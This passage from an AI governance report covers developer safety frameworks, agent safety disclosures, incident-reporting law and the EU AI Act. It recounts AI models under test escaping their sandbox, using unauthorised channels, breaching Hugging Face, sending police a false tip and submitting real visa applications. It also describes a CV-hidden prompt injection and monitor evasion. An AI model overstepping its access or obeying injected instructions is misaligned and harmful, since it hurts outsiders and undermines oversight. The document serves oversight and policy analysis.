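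In this case, self-assessment produced a warning, and Anthropic published it although the policy's wording would have allowed it to wait. However, the public evidence on how strong the case for that warning was comes largely from METR, which depended on Anthropic for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and has since agreed on different terms for evaluators who work inside the company.

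### The case for flexible policies

Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. Rules fixed too early can also produce worse tests. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

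Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It says that if it had a clear lead in highly capable models, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. If it wanted to go ahead mainly because competitors were creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust would have to approve.

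Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. They also warn that if every company measures its risk against its competitors', all their standards could fall together.

The scientific uncertainty is a good reason to keep test methods flexible, but a much weaker reason to leave open who makes the final decision or whether outside reviewers can publish freely, since neither question depends on unsolved science. The argument from competition, if it is right, supports rules that apply to every developer. Anthropic similarly writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the leading developers.

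### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

The parts company would learn little about its vendor's product from even an excellent framework. Staufer and colleagues looked for that kind of information when they compiled the 2025 AI Agent Index. They used AI search tools to find 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met their tests for autonomy, importance and public availability. For each agent they filled in 45 fields from public documents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, and a second person reviewed every entry. They tried some of the interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

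Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

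The companies disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Documentation for 15 agents referred to some kind of safety framework, and ten agents had none. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had it in only one.

Only four of the indexed agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product as having a dedicated report.) All four come from companies that train their own models, and no indexed agent built on another company's model had such an evaluation. The parts company's ordering agent is also built on another company's model.

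Business platforms more often publish certificates for data security and regulatory compliance. These are useful, but they only show how a provider protects its customers' data. An agent on a secure platform could still place orders with a fraudster.

### Safeguards left to the customer

Many businesses assemble their own agents on a platform that supplies the model, the connections to other software and a visual editor. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer safeguards as optional modules and publish little about any that are built in. For seven of the 13 business products, the makers described ways for customers to set up their own safeguards but did not describe any sandboxing. Platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

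On HubSpot's Breeze, a customer creates an agent by filling in a template. The platform automatically chooses an OpenAI model and limits the agent through tool permissions and user roles. It also adds general protections for the model, but the customer is responsible for safeguards specific to the agent. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the system but published neither the method nor the results.

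Dividing the work between platform and customer makes sense because a platform cannot foresee what every customer will build. The parts company knows better than any software vendor how much it normally spends in a night, so it is well placed to set a daily cap. But it is poorly placed to judge whether the model will follow instructions hidden in a supplier's email, or how much protection it loses by leaving an optional module switched off. If the platform assumes that customers will add safeguards, and customers assume that the platform has them built in, the agent may run with none.

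The Index cannot show how often that happens. Its researchers wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. Some providers surely test more than they publish. The researchers also read documents only in English and Mandarin, and the Index stops at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed tests of what their models do with tools, though they were already among the companies that disclosed most.

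Before signing, the parts company could ask the vendor for the results of tests on the ordering agent itself, with its email and payment tools connected, and for a list of which safeguards are on by default. If the vendor won't answer, the company should plan as though those safeguards don't exist and set its own limits before the agent places its first order.

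## Testing and internal use by developers, and the duty to report incidents

AI developers use unannounced models for testing, research and everyday work like writing code. Outsiders cannot ask about these models because they do not know the models exist, and many legal duties begin only when a company sells or releases a system.

### Why duties begin at release

AI laws take their starting point from product safety, where checks happen when goods go on sale. This makes sense for a toaster, which can hardly hurt the public before it is sold. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) find that AI laws also assume development comes before use, the danger comes mainly from outside customers, and duties should start when the product reaches the market.

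An AI model can do work and cause harm inside the company that developed it, without ever being released. Models used internally often have fewer restrictions than the versions on sale. Developers use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal agent may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other models. After a release, users complain about problems and outside researchers test the model, but outsiders usually learn about internal use only what the developer chooses to tell them. Regulators in some other industries oversee companies without waiting for a product release. Nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

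### Three gaps, law by law

Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill. They found gaps in what these measures cover, when companies must reassess a model, and what regulators can find out.

It is unclear how far the EU AI Act, the California and New York laws, and the Senate bill cover testing and internal use. The EU AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", which probably includes a developer's own working agents, but it excludes research, testing and development before that point. California and New York define deployment as giving a third party access, but they also require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the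 company, and neither law defines "extensively". The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code and training data on request, but its main sanction is a ban on release, which would have little effect on a company that uses its model only internally.

Developers also change internal models faster than the laws require them to report the changes. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then trains it on company code and connects it to new tools throughout February. If each of 60 changes makes the model 1% more productive, the total gain is 82% (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82). California and New York require a summary of internal risks every quarter, but between summaries a company must disclose only the changes that meet its own criteria. The EU code handles this better because new tools or abilities can trigger a reassessment, though the developer still decides whether a change is material.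 The Senate bill treats release as a single event and provides only for annual updates to Congress.

The last gap is that a regulator can demand documents about an internal model only if it knows the model exists, and it usually learns that from the developer. New York requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California has no register, but it protects some employees who report dangers. Both states receive summaries that they cannot independently check. In the EU, a developer must give the authorities a detailed report when it places a model on the market, but only a general description of its safety process before then.

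Since Kwon and Casper's analysis in January 2026, Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires a yearly independent audit. On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. These changes mostly put existing rules into effect, but they leave the line between testing and use as unclear as before.

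### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how good several models were at hacking. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

OpenAI had left off several safeguards that its customers get, including standing instructions, an automatic review of the agent's actions, and filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work. It wanted to know what the models could do in order to choose suitable safeguards for release. It had a good reason to switch off the filters, because a model that refuses half the exercises will look less dangerous than it is.

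That reason doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already had AI monitors reading its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Küsters, quoted in cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting a known case afterwards is different from raising a useful alarm at the time. The objection is fair, since a live monitor also produces false alarms, but here staff had already noticed signs of trouble without one.

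| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident and made repairs; testing then resumed |
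| 11–12 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation, which connected the company's models to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation |

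In May, about six weeks before the 5 July incident, an employee saw agents doing what the test environment was supposed to prevent. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the May observations were. They repaired the damage and let the tests continue. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). In its blog post the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have", which seems more accurate.

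Executives may have been warned even earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen messages.

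OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Those rules directly address the failure of 27 June, if staff follow them. Whether OpenAI owes anyone compensation and whether anyone committed a crime are separate questions that depend largely on fault and intention.

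### A false police tip and 20 visa applications

OpenAI's disclosure of its accident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three in which Claude had reached the open internet (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the access on, so Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic already had the records of these incidents but had not noticed the incidents before this review.

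In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. During testing, one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Another incident involved 20 US visa applications. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

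The State Department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The model had submitted the first application in May and the other 19 in August. But Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late September, and it told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Most of the delay came before the discovery, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference without better monitoring.

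The White House responded through its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. In a statement on 9 October, the task force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". The statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cited no statute and set no penalty.

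### Who has to report what

Five existing or proposed rules are relevant to incidents like these, but all of them are aimed at model developers, not at deployers such as the parts company.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | To whom | Do tests count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for serious harm | EU AI Office | Disputed if the model is unreleased |
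| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones | Three kinds of incident that involve actual harm, and one that involves deceiving the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, except deception that the test was designed to elicit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models with a link to the state | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services | The same as in California |
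| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Resisting shutdown, evading monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | No |
| Super Intelligence Force notice | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | Immediately | Federal government; for Anthropic, also those affected and the public | Apparently yes, since tests prompted it |

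The notice is the broadest and vaguest. Read literally, it would require the developer of the ordering agent's model to report the parts company's 40 fraudulent orders, even though the developer may never hear about them. A few days after the statement, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

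### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

California law probably did not require the breach to be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the state's definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require injury, death or damage on a huge scale, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

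OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skills, not deception, so the breach arguably met the condition about tests. But it is unclear whether the models deceived anyone or simply used every route they could find. Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophe condition is the hardest to meet, because the financial loss was limited and nobody was hurt. California officials later said the incident fell below the threshold, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes.

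The definition also requires a company to classify an incident too early. The reporting duty depends on whether the model was deceptive and what the incident implies about future risk, and establishing either may take a long investigation. New York's shorter deadline would not help, because it applies to the same narrow set of incidents. New York's law was also not yet in force in July.

The EU's rules are stronger, but how they apply is unsettled. Sol was on sale in Europe, so DIGITAL SME, a trade association for small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it. Sol's part was not trivial, since it copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. It is less clear whether the Act covers the unreleased model. The code of practice covers a model's whole life, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked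 German wiki* points out that the Act's duties apply to such models only once a company places them on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal agents in regular use. It probably does not cover a model that is still only being tested.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, so the question of scope did not prevent them from learning of the incident. But GovAI notes that the EU rules require no independent investigation. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until 2 August, so in July it could not have penalised a company for failing to report an incident.

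According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), UK and EU rules on reporting personal data breaches apply even when no human carried out the attack. The organisation in charge of the data must notify the regulator. If the models had reached personal data, Hugging Face, as the victim, might therefore have had to report the attack even though the models' developer did not have to.

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would probably not have applied either. It would let the government order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Lieu's office presented the breach as proof that mandatory safeguards are needed. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured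 testing", and Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger its emergency powers. The text is dated 13 July, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion before they knew that a test had caused the breach.

It is arguable whether the exclusion applies. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live systems were not, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Removing the exclusion might not be enough, because the bill covers companies that sell access to a powerful system and earn revenue from "such technology", and an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. The sponsors could fix both problems by covering every powerful model that a qualifying company operates, and by ending the exclusion once a model affects anyone outside the test. Like the Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill lapses if Congress does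 not pass it by early January 2027.

The Super Intelligence Force notice would have covered the breach on any reading, but it came almost three months later.

The Kill Switch bill's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company "becomes aware" of an incident, so it depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, and a team noticed such access in late May. If that access had been a reportable incident and the team's knowledge had counted, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the breach. If only senior leaders' knowledge counts, a company can postpone its deadline by failing to pass warnings on to them. A reporting law should therefore start the deadline when any employee responsible for testing or security becomes aware of the incident.

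### Fuller reports and disclosure of internal use

The state laws would have revealed little even if they had applied. Arnold and Llerena note that these laws require a report to include hardly more than the date and a short summary. A useful report would also explain how secure the test environment was, which safeguards were off, how long the company took to notice the problem and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI eventually published much of this voluntarily, but members of Congress had to ask Anthropic for comparable detail by letter. A follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs from Anthropic's tests.

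Arnold and Llerena propose wider reporting duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Companies would file a short notice at first and a full account once they had contained the problem. Agencies could investigate and adjust the list of reportable events. Their proposal suits agents better than existing laws do, because the most useful warning may be an escape that does no damage.

Incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers also report regularly on their internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would disclose how long its agents work without human direction, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested its monitors by trying to fool them.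 The public would get summaries, while regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details, because publishing too much could help competitors or show a misaligned model how its monitors work.

A truthful answer about monitoring in spring 2026 could have revealed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests. But the proposal applies to models that do privileged work inside the company, such as research or maintaining its infrastructure, so it may not cover a model that is only taking a test. Kwon and Casper suggest a trigger based on whether a system operates with reduced safeguards, which would have covered the hacking tests. Regulators would still have to rely on the company to tell them when safeguards are reduced.

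### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, so they can check some of what a company reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

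The second visit shows how much an investigation depends on its terms. The investigators could not query the unreleased model or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), they still established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its results.

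Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. A promise of access does not settle what the evaluators may publish or what the company may remove.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control over them. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would also state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, so that readers would know when the missing evidence was important.

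Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite banking as an industry where on-site examination is already common. But bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes the findings, whereas embedded AI evaluators are there by agreement with the company they examine. In May, one of OpenAI's own teams had seen the problem, so an embedded evaluator would have helped only by noticing the same signs and taking them to someone with the power to stop the tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if the company fails to act.

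### The case for lighter rules on research

Developers have good reasons to want some freedom in testing. Anthropic, quoted by PBS, argues that safety testing of a model takes place before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". A law that required all the safeguards of a public release during tests would make dangerous abilities harder to find. Kwon and Casper also warn that drawing the line between research and use too tightly could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. The line is hard to draw because the same internal agent may be doing routine work while providing data for its own improvement.

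Strict reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found the incidents it disclosed in July by searching its records, and a company that doesn't search would have had none to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies don't gain by skipping them. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. The White House appears to be moving in a similar direction. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

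These arguments justify leeway over what happens inside a test environment, but they are much weaker once a model reaches the systems of others who, like Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Reporting such cases would also be a small burden. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. The October disclosures showed that there were more, but even ten times as many would require only 30 short notices.

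A reasonable law would let developers design their own tests but require them to report within, say, three days of learning that a model under test had affected an outsider. It is less clear how they should report escapes that affected nobody else. Developers could include these in the quarterly summaries that California already requires, which would keep the burden low. But what OpenAI's team saw in late May would then have appeared in a summary for April to June, and the state might not have read it until after the breach. Until developers can show that they stop a test when a model gets out, they should report these escapes promptly too.

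## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's reporting duties for model developers are one part of the AI Act, a broader law in force since August 2024. The Act sets rules for companies that build, sell or use AI systems in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. As with other product-safety laws, providers mostly check their own products before selling them, and authorities can step in afterwards. The Act has no legal category for agents, so the duties of an agent's provider and deployer depend on how the Act's general categories apply to it.

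### From AI system to high-risk system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with each element of this definition and concludes that they meet all of them. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents meet the definition.

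The Act imposes few duties that apply to all AI systems. It bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation, and Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Most of the other duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also generally high-risk if Annex III lists its intended use. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

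The AI Act classifies an agent by its use, whatever its underlying technology. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties, even if both use the same model and the same kind of software. Coding agents are usually in the lighter category too. Amazon's Kiro would normally stay in that category whatever permissions an engineer gave it, although those permissions determine how much it can delete.

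### Intended purpose and disclaimers

Many agents can do almost any office task, including several on the list. The Act classifies them by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Taken alone, that definition might let a provider avoid the heaviest duties by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms of service.

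The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would make this much harder. If a provider presents a system as suitable for all sorts of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A vendor whose terms prohibit using its agent for recruitment, but whose website shows the agent ranking applicants, would therefore be selling a high-risk system.

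The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses such as recruitment and public-sector decisions. If the final guidelines keep this approach, those providers will have to narrow their marketing or meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

Under the draft, a provider must assess components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, according to a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons. A vendor could not avoid the rules by having one agent read applications and another rank them. Adding human approval does not change the classification either, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

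According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the Commission was supposed to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026 and took comments on the draft until 23 June. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

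For now, providers classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before legislators had settled the Act's final text, so the share may be lower today. But some agents remain hard to classify. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff falls under "vocational training".

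### Providers, deployers and the ordering agent

When a vendor builds an agent on another company's model, the Act places separate duties on the model's developer for the model, on the vendor for the agent, and on the deployer for how it uses the agent. Companies that supply the agent's tools, such as a payment service, usually fit none of these roles, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate.

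A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The heaviest model duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10^25 calculations and any others the Commission designates. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has confirmed that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it.

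A vendor that trains a model further can become a model provider itself. Non-binding Commission guidelines set the cutoff at one third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that would be about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, far more than a vendor normally needs to adapt a model.

A deployer can more easily become the provider of a high-risk system, by putting its name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the parts company started using its ordering agent to screen job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for software it did not write.

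In such cases, an amendment adopted in June 2026 requires the original vendor to share technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But the vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use, so a vendor that follows the draft guidelines and clearly excludes such uses may owe its customers no help. This is fair to a vendor that gave a plain warning, but it does not help the job applicants.

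| Question | Answer for the ordering agent | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Replacing the model with simple fixed rules |
| Is it high-risk? | No, if the vendor consistently sells it for buying parts | Marketing it for any office task, or using it to screen job applicants |
| Does its model have systemic risk? | Yes, if it is one of the most advanced models | Building the agent on a smaller model |
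| Who is the provider? | The vendor for the agent, the model developer for the model | The parts company changing the purpose to a high-risk one |
| Who is the deployer? | The parts company | Another organisation running the agent under its own authority |

The closest of Nannini and colleagues' categories is agents for finance and accounting, which are high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. The Act's high-risk duties would therefore not have applied on the night of the 40 orders, and they won't apply to such an agent once they take effect. The vendor would have to make sure the agent tells people at suppliers that it is an AI, and data protection law would cover personal details in their emails, but neither rule limits what the agent can spend.

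This gap looks deliberate, because the high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and bad purchases that lose a company money usually don't threaten any of these.

### Risk management and accuracy

Suppose the vendor adapts the same software for recruitment, a use that triggers the high-risk duties. The new agent reads applications, ranks them, books interviews and sends rejections overnight. One applicant hides an instruction in their CV telling the agent to reject everyone else.

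Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently. The provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, which many tasks given to agents don't have. For example, two sensible recruiters might rank the same applicants differently.

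An average can hide even an obvious error. If the agent handles 10,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 40 in one night because of the hidden instruction, its accuracy for the year could still be 99.6%. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the technical standards meant to fill in the details offer general measures of accuracy but no minimum score.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness a better fit, because it concerns whether a system keeps working as conditions change. But the Act mostly describes robustness as resistance to faults, achieved through backups and fail-safe plans. They give the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that pushed up margins at drivers' expense. No component had to break, and a backup would not have helped. They think a regulator could still read Article 15 as requiring protection against failures that arise between agents.

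Article 9 requires the provider to identify and manage risks throughout the system's life, including after release. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harm that emerges unexpectedly once an agent is in use.

That limit matters less for known dangers such as prompt injection. The vendor can foresee that someone will hide instructions in a CV and can prevent the part of the agent that reads applications from sending emails. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to address this kind of restriction, which is enforced outside the model. For agents, Article 15's cybersecurity requirement may well be more useful than its accuracy requirement.

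### Who has to carry out human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, override its output and halt it "in a safe state". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that overseers can do all this for many agents. Stopping the recruitment agent, for instance, would not undo the 40 rejections it had already sent.

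Nannini and colleagues instead suggest matching the oversight to each action. The provider would sort the agent's possible actions into types and give each type a risk level, which the software could adjust to the circumstances. Booking an interview might go ahead automatically, while a rejection would wait for a recruiter. This follows Article 14's principle that oversight should reflect the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. This approach would have kept the 40 rejections from going out overnight, although a tired recruiter could still approve them in the morning.

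Article 26 requires a deployer to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, keep its logs, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a night clerk with no power to stop the recruitment agent would not qualify.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these duties leave a gap because providers must design oversight measures but deployers do not have to put them into practice. They argue that deployers' general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and that the duty to monitor requires only passive observation.

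The gap is probably narrower than that. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense unless deployers are expected to implement those measures. If the instructions say that a recruiter must review every rejection, an employer that turns the review off is probably breaking the law.

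The argument is stronger when the instructions are vague. If they mention only "suitable human review", an employer could have someone glance at a weekly summary and claim to have complied. Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep the instructions light, since demanding ones make the product less attractive. Regulators could fix much of this by specifying how precise the instructions have to be, which wouldn't require amending the Act.

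Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer using an AI agent for recruitment would therefore be exempt. Gardhouse and colleagues add that occasional assessments suit agents poorly, because an agent's behaviour can change between them. Deployers must update the assessment if relevant elements change, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

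### Loss of control in the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how model developers can meet their duties under the Act. It is voluntary. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta had refused. Gardhouse and colleagues say that following the code creates a presumption of compliance, while Nannini and colleagues more cautiously call it an indicative route to compliance.

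The code requires developers of models with systemic risk to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which a model's behaviour escapes effective human oversight. They have to test the model with tools attached, model possible scenarios, use independent evaluators and add a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold back its release until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

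These requirements address the risks of AI agents. A developer might, for example, give a model a long job such as handling customer requests, then change the conditions and check whether it starts to pursue its goal in harmful ways. The code also tells developers to consider whether a model can evade oversight or collude with other AI systems.

The code gives much less guidance on what to do if a model does these things. Gardhouse and colleagues found nothing specific on emergency stops or procedures for overseeing agents, only a brief reference to making a model's reasoning transparent. The code lists safeguards for groups of agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but developers decide which are appropriate. Two companies could therefore find the same danger, respond very differently and both claim to have followed the code.

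The code is more specific about who inside the company is responsible. Developers must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for dividing these roles. Clear roles might have helped OpenAI act on the warnings it had before the Hugging Face breach.

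### Bad fit or difficult compliance

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act applies to agents but fits them badly. They think it was written for systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and a neat division of responsibility between companies. A deployer can make an agent more dangerous by giving it new tools or permissions, yet may take on no additional duties. They want regulators to pay more attention to the environment an agent works in, and to draw on contract, liability and financial law.

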